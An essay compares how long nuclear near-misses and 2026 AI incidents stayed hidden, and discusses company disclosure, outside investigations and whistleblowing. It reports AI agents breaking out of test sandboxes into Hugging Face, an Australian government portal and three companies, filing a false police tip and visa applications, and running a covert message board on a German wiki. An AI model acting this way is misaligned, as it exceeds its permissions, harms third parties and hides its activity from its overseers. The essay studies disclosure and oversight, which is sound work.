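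The first reason fits many data breach laws, which mainly protect people whose personal data has been stolen, but it does not show that the breach was unimportant to anyone else. If OpenAI's methods are as powerful as the company believes, a thief could sell them or pass them on. The executives judged the hacker's connections without help from the FBI, the agency best placed to check them. They may have been right, but the FBI had no chance to disagree, and neither did anyone else outside the company until the details reached a newspaper about fifteen months after the meeting, even though OpenAI had several hundred employees at the time.

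OpenAI gave a similar explanation in 2026. That spring, its agents took over a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers counted about 17,000 posts by the agents. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company later said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that a spokesperson also denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

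In both cases the company classified the event as something it had no duty to disclose, and the classification was defensible. A wiki full of strange posts is much less serious than a break-in. Still, the site belonged to someone else, and only OpenAI could explain where the posts had come from. The researchers had to rebuild the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

### An inquiry with limits

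A company that invites outside investigators can still decide what they look at. OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach is the best-documented example. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine what its agents had done. California officials had said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, and the investigators had access because OpenAI granted it.

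Wijk and colleagues disclose that OpenAI set the period under investigation as the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July 2026. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that shorter period as the whole scope. The three investigators spent six days on site. They agreed to answer seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation between agents and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

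The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended, or how effective the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. They did not cover events before or after the 18 days, including the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They did not check whether the agents had attacked targets other than Hugging Face.

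METR had published an outline of what such an investigation should cover. OpenAI's terms matched much of it but left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answers to those questions would help someone predict the next incident.

Within these terms, OpenAI gave the investigators unusually good access. It planned for two days on site, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about how it had chosen the data. The set of agent transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. The investigators could also question nine of the company's researchers in some depth. They established how many agents took part, what the agents did and in what order, and how the agents reasoned about it.

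Other limits came from the size of the incident rather than from OpenAI. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents and warned that the agents had made errors. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not rule out that agents had tampered with some records before OpenAI copied them, though they thought this was unlikely to have changed much.

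OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They stood by their conclusions, but wrote that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. Admitting this is to their credit, and it is also good evidence that investigators who depend on invitations cannot be entirely independent.

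Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers had done a good job but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". Published accounts leave unclear when those failures began. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, while the Inquirer reports that staff did not notice the agents' message board for weeks. An inquiry into what the company knew and when could have resolved the difference, but the agreed terms excluded such an inquiry.

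A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also appeared, asked for editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The Board does not need an airline's invitation to investigate. METR is a non-profit without legal powers and could not match this, so the comparison is really an argument for a law. METR itself has called for independent researchers to conduct or at least review root cause investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

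### Promises to disclose

After the wiki episode became public, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. On 16 September 2026 it published those standards as a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI released six reports with the framework and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

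Under the framework any employee may flag a possible incident, and the company's safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days.
- It aims to publish cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
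- Complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify an outside party, have no fixed timetable.

OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track. The deadlines therefore apply to milder incidents, and the company has made its weakest commitments on the incidents that outsiders most urgently need to know about. A complicated break-in does take longer to understand than a model uploading a file without permission, but OpenAI could have set a deadline for a first, incomplete notice.

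The framework would improve on the wiki case, because it covers behaviour that falls short of a security breach. It would not obviously cover the 2023 breach, in which a human hacker took the information and no model misbehaved. OpenAI has said separately that it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. One of the six reports concerned an event from October 2025, and the company said the six did not represent the full range or severity of the incidents it knew about.

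A month later, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately. On 15 October Lehane promised that OpenAI would immediately alert affected government agencies and organisations in Singapore once it was "confident" that an incident had occurred. He set no deadline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would impose one. He added that some people want a deep analysis before they hear from the company, while others want to know at once.

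A company can send a short warning first and the analysis later. If it promises only to act immediately after becoming confident, it also gets to decide when it is confident enough. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI identified the Australian incident in August and told the government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI should have been much faster and said it was now working with Australia on reporting protocols.

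### What confidentiality is good for

Some of this secrecy protects people outside the company. If agents got into a system through a flaw that its owner has not yet repaired, a full account could help criminals do the same. Security researchers customarily tell the software's maker about a flaw privately and publish later. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies a version of this custom to flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's products, and Lehane has cited the standards for software flaws as a model for AI incidents. But those standards often include a time limit. Google's Project Zero team normally gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

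Protecting third parties' privacy is another good reason for companies to limit what they disclose. An agent that enters a health portal or a company's customer database may see people's personal information, and publishing a detailed list of what it opened could expose them a second time.

Companies also need their employees to report mistakes candidly. Engineers who expect their internal messages to appear in the press will write fewer of them, and OpenAI's framework depends on employees flagging what they see. In aviation, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System handles this problem by removing names and other identifying details from pilots' and controllers' reports of close calls before adding them to a public database.

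These are reasons to delay or omit some details, but a company can still publish when an incident happened, what kind of system the agent reached and whom the company has told, without describing the flaw or naming the employee who noticed. None of them justifies keeping the incident from the affected organisation, which needs the information to repair its systems and warn its customers. The reasons also weaken with time, because a flaw no longer needs to be kept secret once everyone has repaired it.

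OpenAI's silence about the 2023 breach is hard to defend on any of these grounds. The company could have disclosed the intrusion into its messaging system without revealing employees' messages or how the hacker got in. It had no customer privacy to protect either, because the executives' own reason for silence was that the hacker had taken no customer information.

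## How long do incidents stay hidden?

A newspaper reported the 2023 break-in at OpenAI about fifteen months after the company's staff heard of it, whereas the American public waited decades for the full story of Goldsboro. Other well-known cases follow the same pattern, but together they are weak evidence that AI companies keep secrets for a much shorter time than nuclear governments did. Nearly all the known AI incidents are recent, and an incident from the summer of 2026 has not had time to stay hidden for long.

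### Nine cases

The table gives the five dates for each of five nuclear near-misses and four lab incidents. In the nuclear rows, the affected party is the country that a mistaken attack would have hit, and the authority is the senior command or political leadership on the side that nearly made the mistake. NORAD is the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks.

| Case | Happened | Responsible organisation noticed | Affected party found out | Authority learned | Public learned |
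|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet submarine B-59 | 27 October 1962 | Same day (officers aboard) | 2002 | Unclear | 2002 |
| NORAD false alarm | 9 November 1979 | Within minutes | Within days, from the press | Same day | Within about two days |
| Petrov's false alarm | 26 September 1983 | Within minutes | 1990s | Same day | 1990s |
| Able Archer 83 | 7–11 November 1983 | At the time (Soviet command) | From 1984, through intelligence | At the time | In pieces from the later 1980s |
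| Norwegian rocket | 25 January 1995 | Within minutes | 26 January 1995 | Same day | 26 January 1995 |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026, on its own | Date not public | 16 July 2026 (breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026, reportedly the 18th | August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 | By 23 September 2026 |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
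| US visa applications | One in May 2026; 19 in August of 2025 or 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |

### Three alarms

In October 1962, the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, at the height of the missile crisis, US destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped small practice charges to make it surface, unaware of the torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and were worn down by heat and bad air. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then talked to two other officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface instead.

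Orlov's account came out in Russia in 2002 and reached a much wider audience that October, when veterans of the crisis met in Havana for its fortieth anniversary. Some fellow submariners doubt that Savitsky gave the order. But no one disputes that the submarine under the practice charges had a nuclear weapon, and most of the Americans who had spent forty years studying the crisis hadn't known that.

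Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. How much depended on Petrov is debatable, since Soviet leaders would probably have wanted radar confirmation before launching missiles.

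Petrov's superiors knew about the alarm that night and opened an inquiry. The public heard about it only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when his former commander, General Yury Votintsev, described it in his memoirs and journalists went looking for Petrov. By then he had retired on a small pension. He said he had been reprimanded for leaving gaps in his logbook, and that if the army had rewarded him, it would have had to punish the people responsible for the faulty satellites.

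The Norwegian rocket incident became public after one day. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket climbing off the coast of Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, the communications set for ordering a strike. Analysts disagree about how close he came to ordering one, and he may have welcomed a chance to look decisive while the war in Chechnya was going badly.

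In these cases, nuclear secrecy lasted from one day to forty years, depending on who had seen what and whether anyone in charge wanted to talk. Yeltsin wanted to talk, but the only witnesses on the submarine B-59 were a few officers under Soviet military discipline.

### Four AI incidents

Hugging Face found and stopped the July 2026 break-in itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI said the agent was its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say when.

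The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to search its old records, and in August it found the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which had happened two months earlier. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told The Straits Times that the search covered 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, with AI systems flagging material for people to examine. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion if the reported date of 18 June is right. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) puts the time between discovery and notice at a month. OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

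Anthropic's false murder tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that the company had told to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone matching a description and leaving the name and contact fields empty. The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it. Police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, and they then found it in the site's records, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The two sides met the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Police announced the incident on the morning of 9 October, before Anthropic published its planned report,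 according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

The police had a copy of the tip for 81 days. They could in principle have found it first, as Hugging Face found its intruder, but it was in a spam folder, where people don't normally look for evidence of a runaway AI model.

Anthropic also found the visa applications in late September, and told the State Department on 8 October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a department official who said that an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 applications in August and one in May, but it doesn't give the years. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025 and the single one to May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, published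 in Greece, puts the single application first and the other 19 in August 2026. The lag for those 19 was six to ten weeks if HuffPost is right, and more than thirteen months if PJ Media is.

Anthropic could settle how long the incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) stayed hidden by adding a sentence that gives the year of each one. The company explains that it gave less detail about each case to avoid exposing weaknesses in the systems of the organisations involved, and at their request, but it is hard to see how a year would help an attacker.

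### Slow to notice, or slow to tell

The dates give a detection lag and a disclosure lag for eight of the nine cases, and the two can differ enormously.

| Case | Detection lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|
| B-59 | None | 40 years |
| NORAD false alarm | Minutes | About two days |
| Petrov's false alarm | Minutes | A decade or more |
| Norwegian rocket | Minutes | One day |
| Hugging Face breach | 7–9 days | 3–5 days for the breach, 8–10 for OpenAI's role |
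| Medicare portal | 6–11 weeks | About 14 weeks |
| Police tip | 72 days | 83 days |
| Visa applications (the 19) | About 3–9 weeks, or more than a year | 6–10 weeks, or more than 13 months |

In the nuclear cases, the people responsible knew almost at once, and any delay after that came from a decision, or at least a habit, of keeping quiet. In the AI cases, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew, as with the police tip.

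The Medicare case reflects worse on OpenAI. If the company did wait a month after discovery, it took about seven and a half weeks to notice the intrusion and more than four weeks to tell the portal's owner. It is understandable that a company would want to finish investigating before it reports to a government, to avoid getting the facts wrong, but the wait would have left Australian officials with a breached portal for a month.

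Like governments, some AI companies have stayed silent about incidents they knew of, as OpenAI did with the 2023 breach and the German wiki. But late detection plays a much larger part in keeping AI incidents hidden than nuclear ones.

AI incidents can be harder to notice than the nuclear ones were. A person took part in each nuclear event, and Petrov knew about his alarm as soon as it sounded, but an AI agent's stray action leaves only a transcript among a great many others. In its first search, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations that it believed involved internet access and found three break-ins, according to SecurityWeek. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a far larger search.

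The searches have also missed incidents. Anthropic's first search overlooked a separate batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR's investigation of the incidents. That batch contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic had missed it for about seven months, and might have missed it for longer without METR's investigation.

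Nearly all of these searches began in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, urged other companies to carry out similar reviews. According to a passage quoted by PJ Media, Anthropic looked first for incidents as serious as those in its cyber tests, and only later for milder ones, such as a model submitting forms it should not have. The police tip surfaced at that later stage. It seems quite possible that if Hugging Face had not spotted its intruder, OpenAI and Anthropic would not have searched their archives when they did, and the Medicare intrusion and the tip would still be undiscovered.

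All these detection lags come from the companies themselves. Outsiders can check when the police received a tip, but not when an engineer first saw the activity in a log. It is also unclear what counts as noticing. An automated monitor might flag a transcript a month before an analyst opens it, and a manager might declare an incident a month after that. If OpenAI counts detection from when it becomes confident, some of what looks like slow detection is actually slow disclosure. Arnold and Llerena listed the time between the Hugging Face breach and its detection among the questions that OpenAI's first account left open. They also point out that state reporting laws require little more than the date of an event and a short summary, which would not reveal how long a company took to notice.

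### Why the AI lags look short

The AI incidents in the table have short disclosure lags partly because they are recent. At the end of November 2026, the Hugging Face breach from that July was about twenty weeks old. Any July incident with a longer lag was still secret, so its lag could not yet be known.

Epidemiologists had the same problem in the 1980s when they tried to estimate how long people carried the AIDS virus before falling ill. Averaging the gap for patients whose date of infection was known gave too short an estimate, because the epidemic was young and the only people already ill were those who had fallen ill quickly. Researchers had to correct for the infected people who were still well.

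A historian who drew up the nuclear table in 1964 would have made the same mistake. The table would have included Goldsboro, because newspapers had covered the B-52 crash in North Carolina, but not B-59. The historian would not have known how close the Goldsboro bomb came to exploding, and might reasonably have written that the US military discloses its accidents within a day or so.

There are already signs that the lag between AI incidents and their disclosure will lengthen. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July were a few weeks to a few months old. The one it disclosed in September was about eight months old, and one of the six reports that OpenAI published that month described an event from eleven months earlier. If PJ Media has the right year for the visa applications, they were more than a year old when the public heard of them. These longer lags could mean that the incidents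 that take longest to emerge are still to come, or that companies are disclosing a backlog of old incidents for the first time.

Incidents that have never been disclosed are missing from both the nuclear and the AI data. The B-59 and Petrov incidents are known largely because the Soviet Union fell and its officers began to write and talk. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have had no such opening, and nobody outside those countries can say how many alarms their officers have kept from escalating. The average delay before disclosure among known nuclear near-misses therefore understates the true average, as it does for AI incidents. The bias is smaller for nuclear incidents because they have had sixty years to come out.

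KQED warned in late July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies did not mean that nothing had happened. Google and Meta have since acknowledged that their models broke into real companies during outside tests. Google took nearly two months to tell the public and did so when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

The four AI cases are also unrepresentative because in each one a model reached somebody else's system, so a record existed outside the company and there was somebody to notify. There may be no outside witness when an agent tampers with its own company's monitoring, or when a company detects the theft of a model and keeps quiet about it. Such incidents are much closer to the situation on B-59. They should be the slowest to come out, and the table contains none.

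### Twenty-five incidents or six hundred

A small calculation shows how little the short lags prove. Suppose that ten incidents from a particular month became public within half a year of happening, and that nobody knows how many others happened in that month. The simplest assumption about the lags is that they follow an exponential distribution. This means that a hidden incident has the same chance of coming out in the next month whether it is a month old or ten years old. If the mean lag is *m* years, the share of incidents that come out within *t* years is

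1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

If the mean lag is one year, about 39% of incidents (1 − e^(−0.5)) come out within half a year. Ten known incidents would then mean about 25 in all, 15 of them still hidden. If the mean lag is thirty years, about 1.7% (1 − e^(−0.5/30)) come out within half a year, and the same ten incidents would mean a total of about 600.

The ten cases and the two mean lags are made up for illustration, and they are not an estimate of what AI companies are hiding. Someone who could see only those ten cases would have almost no way to tell whether the true mean was one year or thirty. The cases' average lag would be about 84 days if the true mean were one year and about 91 days if it were thirty, a difference far smaller than the ordinary scatter among ten cases.

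The two worlds come apart only as time passes:

| True mean lag | Incidents in all | Public after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 25 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 25 |
| Thirty years | About 600 | 10 | 20 | 39 | 93 |

If incidents stay hidden for a mean of one year, disclosures of old incidents soon dwindle. If the mean is thirty years, about ten more incidents from that month come out every half-year for years, each batch older at disclosure than the last.

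Real lags are unlikely to follow one simple curve. The nuclear cases look more like a mixture, with some events becoming public within days because hundreds of people saw them and others staying hidden until a government fell. If AI incidents are also a mixture, the ones that surface early may tell us nothing about the size of the hidden group, which could be empty or enormous. In that respect, the exponential calculation overstates what anyone can infer from ten cases.

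### Evidence that could tell them apart

The most direct test is to wait and count incidents by the date they happened instead of the date they became public. If researchers in 2028 are still learning of new incidents from July 2026 at the same rate as in late 2026, the long mean is the better guess. They need the event date in every disclosure for this, and the dispute about the visa applications shows that they do not always get it. They would also have to allow for reviews like those OpenAI and Anthropic began in July, which can reveal several years' worth of incidents in a single autumn and make a long lag look short, or a short lag look long.

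Outsiders could get an answer sooner by searching a random sample of a company's logs. If the company has already found its incidents, the sample should contain nothing new. If the sample contains one the company missed, there are probably many more in the full archive, because the sample would be a tiny part of it. Anthropic came across a batch of transcripts while preparing files for METR, which is a small, accidental example of why such a search is worth doing. The search would find only what the logs recorded, and outsiders would need the company's permission or a law granting access.

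Another method comes from wildlife biology, where researchers estimate the size of a population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company discloses ten incidents, and that victims, journalists and researchers independently find eight. If four are on both lists, the company has disclosed half of what the outsiders found, which suggests that its ten disclosures are also about half of all incidents, for a total of about twenty. If only one is on both lists, the estimate rises to eighty. Real lists would not be independent, because a company is more likely to disclose an incident that a victim has already noticed, as happened with Hugging Face. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method also cannot count incidents that no outsider had any chance of seeing.

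## Who brings hidden incidents to light?

Organisations seldom reveal their own close calls unprompted. A retired general's memoirs made Petrov's alarm public, and people outside OpenAI learned of the 2023 break-in there only after two people told The New York Times. Some people who reveal incidents risk prison, some risk their jobs or savings, and others risk almost nothing because they work outside the organisation. These risks affect how soon an incident becomes public and how much of it is revealed.

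### Leaks to the press

In August 2007, an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Louisiana, thinking the warheads were dummies. The missiles were due to be retired, and staff at Minot had failed to check properly before loading a set that still held real warheads. After ground crews in Louisiana discovered the mistake, the news quickly reached the defense secretary, Robert Gates, and the president. The public learned of it on 5 September, six days after the flight, when the Military Times newspapers reported it, citing officers who asked not to be named. The Pentagon then confirmed the story.

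The Air Force might never have announced the mistake on its own. Its policy was to neither confirm nor deny where nuclear weapons were, and it had to make a one-time exception that October to explain the flight. It relieved several commanders and took dozens of airmen off nuclear duties. In June 2008 Gates removed the civilian and military heads of the Air Force, after learning that the military had also sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan by mistake. Gates might have taken these steps without publicity, but Congress and the press could not have followed them. The government is not known to have prosecuted the officers who talked.

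Google's case took longer to come to light. In May 2026, its Gemini model entered the protected systems of three real companies during a test run by Irregular, the outside firm that also tested models for Meta and Anthropic. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

Google confirmed the incident four months after the test, but Fischer and Presta put its delay at nearly two months. The difference is the time before Google knew. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which summarises the Journal's article, says that Irregular told Google at the end of July. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *ИИ "Джемини" е проникнал в 3 компании при тестове за сигурност* also gives July. Google therefore knew for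 about seven weeks before it spoke publicly, and none of these accounts suggests that it knew earlier. Irregular took at least two months after the test to tell Google, and it has not said when it noticed the breaches.

Google did tell the three companies and federal authorities, though it has not said when. It gave two reasons for not telling the public: the model had done no harm, and it had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which outside researchers look for flaws in a company's systems and report them. The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite researchers to test their systems, and nothing suggests that these three had invited tests by Gemini. The argument about harm is stronger, but Google was judging its own conduct, and the public could not dispute that judgement because it had not been told.

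It is also unclear whether this was a leak. The Journal may have had a source inside one of the companies, but a reporter might also have followed public clues and asked Google directly. Irregular had already published a report about tests in which a fictional target turned out to share its name with a real internet domain. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Irregular worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and the first three had already admitted to incidents of their own.

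### Going public by name

In May 2015, William McNeilly, a young weapons technician in the Royal Navy, published a long report online under his own name. He had just been on patrol on HMS Victorious, one of the submarines that carry Britain's Trident nuclear missiles. He alleged about 30 failings in safety and security, from faulty equipment to poor identity checks at the base, and called Trident a disaster waiting to happen. McNeilly wrote that he had raised his concerns with superiors first and that they did nothing. He had left his unit without permission, and a few days later he gave himself up to police at Edinburgh Airport.

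The navy investigated, and Defence Secretary Michael Fallon told Parliament later that month that the claims were wrong, based on a partial understanding, or about past events that the navy already knew of. The navy discharged McNeilly in June without a court martial. A junior sailor could well have misread some of what he saw. But the navy was investigating itself, and the evidence that would show who was right about the equipment stayed secret, so the public couldn't check his allegations.

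In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the best-known open protest by AI company staff, a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to allow a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

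The letter disclosed no incident. Its signatories argued that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) treats this as the central problem, since many of the most serious risks at AI companies are not yet against any law. The letter came weeks after OpenAI had backed down over its exit agreements, so its own effect is hard to judge. But it made the complaint difficult to dismiss as coming from one disgruntled employee, as McNeilly's could be.

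### Pressing for repairs from inside

Some insiders only want the problem fixed and never intend to tell the public. Bob Peurifoy and fellow engineers at Sandia National Laboratories spent most of two decades trying to get the military to make its older nuclear weapons safer.

For years, designers had said that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was one in a million. When Bill Stevens became head of Sandia's new nuclear safety department in 1968, he noticed that nobody had said what the figure applied to. If it meant one in a million for each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, then the chance that some weapon would explode was about

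10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

The military adopted a stricter standard that year. It limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a warhead's life in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident such as a crash or fire. Stan Spray's team at Sandia then burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they would fail. The team found that fire could turn a circuit board from an insulator into a conductor, so electricity in a burning bomb might flow where its designers had assumed it couldn't. By 1972 Sandia had worked out a safer design.

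Peurifoy took charge of weapon development in 1973. Reading the accident reports at Sandia frightened him, and he required the safer design in every new weapon. The weapons already in service were a harder problem, because only the military could decide to alter or retire them. When he and his boss briefed Sandia's other managers in February 1974, the responses ranged from indifference to open opposition. Some objected that asking for repairs would imply that Sandia had made mistakes. The armed services were also the laboratory's main customers.

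The military did not take the older weapons off alert until 1990, some 16 years after that briefing. The Washington Post reported on the safety problems that spring, and in June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered one of the most worrying weapons, a short-range missile, off the bombers that stood ready to fly. The evidence came from Peurifoy's years of internal argument, with some of the pressure coming from Congress and the press. Working from the inside did achieve something, since the new weapons were safer from the start. But for 16 years people living near the bases didn't know that the engineers responsible for the bombs thought some of them unsafe.

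A similar dispute may have occurred at OpenAI in 2026. Some of its investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of stray agent activity, but others at the company, including legal advisers, resisted, according to four people quoted in a Reuters report that NDTV ran as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. If the four people are right, the dispute reached the press within months rather than years.

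Nobody can count how often raising concerns internally works. If an engineer at an AI company persuades a manager to fix a safety problem before anything happens, nobody outside hears about it, so the public record contains mostly failed attempts. Some of those end badly for the person who objected. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and that uncertainty might reasonably deter a colleague from raising a similar objection.

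### Outsiders who notice

Outsiders have found AI incidents without help from insiders. Hugging Face, for example, announced the July 2026 intrusion into its systems before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) made the incident public on 4 September, but a small group of researchers had discovered it. They included Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety non-profit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher. In late August they were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents when they found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German site for programmers. OpenAI's agents had been using it as a message board since May.

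The researchers used several pieces of evidence to link the edits to OpenAI, none conclusive alone. About half the accounts had names that suggested a connection to the company. Server logs traced much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees appeared to have visited the site afterwards. OpenAI complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication, but later confirmed the incident.

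In June, a moderator of a German wiki was already deleting pages made by OpenAI agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, but there was no public explanation of where the pages came from. OpenAI could have explained them but said nothing, although Reuters' sources said that its officials had known for weeks before publication. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, describes the activity as "undetected until late August", which is true only in the sense that no outsider had understood it before then. The researchers traced the pages to OpenAI, but they could not have learned from the wiki that the company's leaders had kept quiet, which Reuters learned from insiders.

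Outsiders also watched governments' nuclear accidents, but they often had their own reasons to keep quiet. In 1968 a Soviet submarine, K-129, sank in the Pacific with nuclear missiles aboard. The Soviet navy could not find it, but the US Navy did, and in 1974 the CIA secretly raised part of the wreck. American newspapers revealed the operation in early 1975. The US government had known about the accident for years but had not told the public, because that would have revealed how well it could listen to the ocean and ended its chance of recovering the wreck.

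### What a government insider risks

An American official who tells a reporter about a nuclear near-miss may be committing a crime. The Espionage Act of 1917 forbids giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it, if the person giving it has reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign country. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. The act has no exception for disclosures that serve the public, and courts have generally refused to let defendants use that as a defence. If the information is Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act adds further penalties, up to life imprisonment for someone who intended to harm the country.

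Prosecutors have only occasionally used these powers against press leaks. The first person they convicted under the Espionage Act for leaking to the press was Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst who gave satellite photographs to a defence magazine in the 1980s. Losing a security clearance is a more common risk, because almost every job with nuclear weapons requires one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Later rules forbid agencies to revoke clearances in retaliation for whistleblowing, but an employee usually has to complain first to the agency that revoked the clearance.

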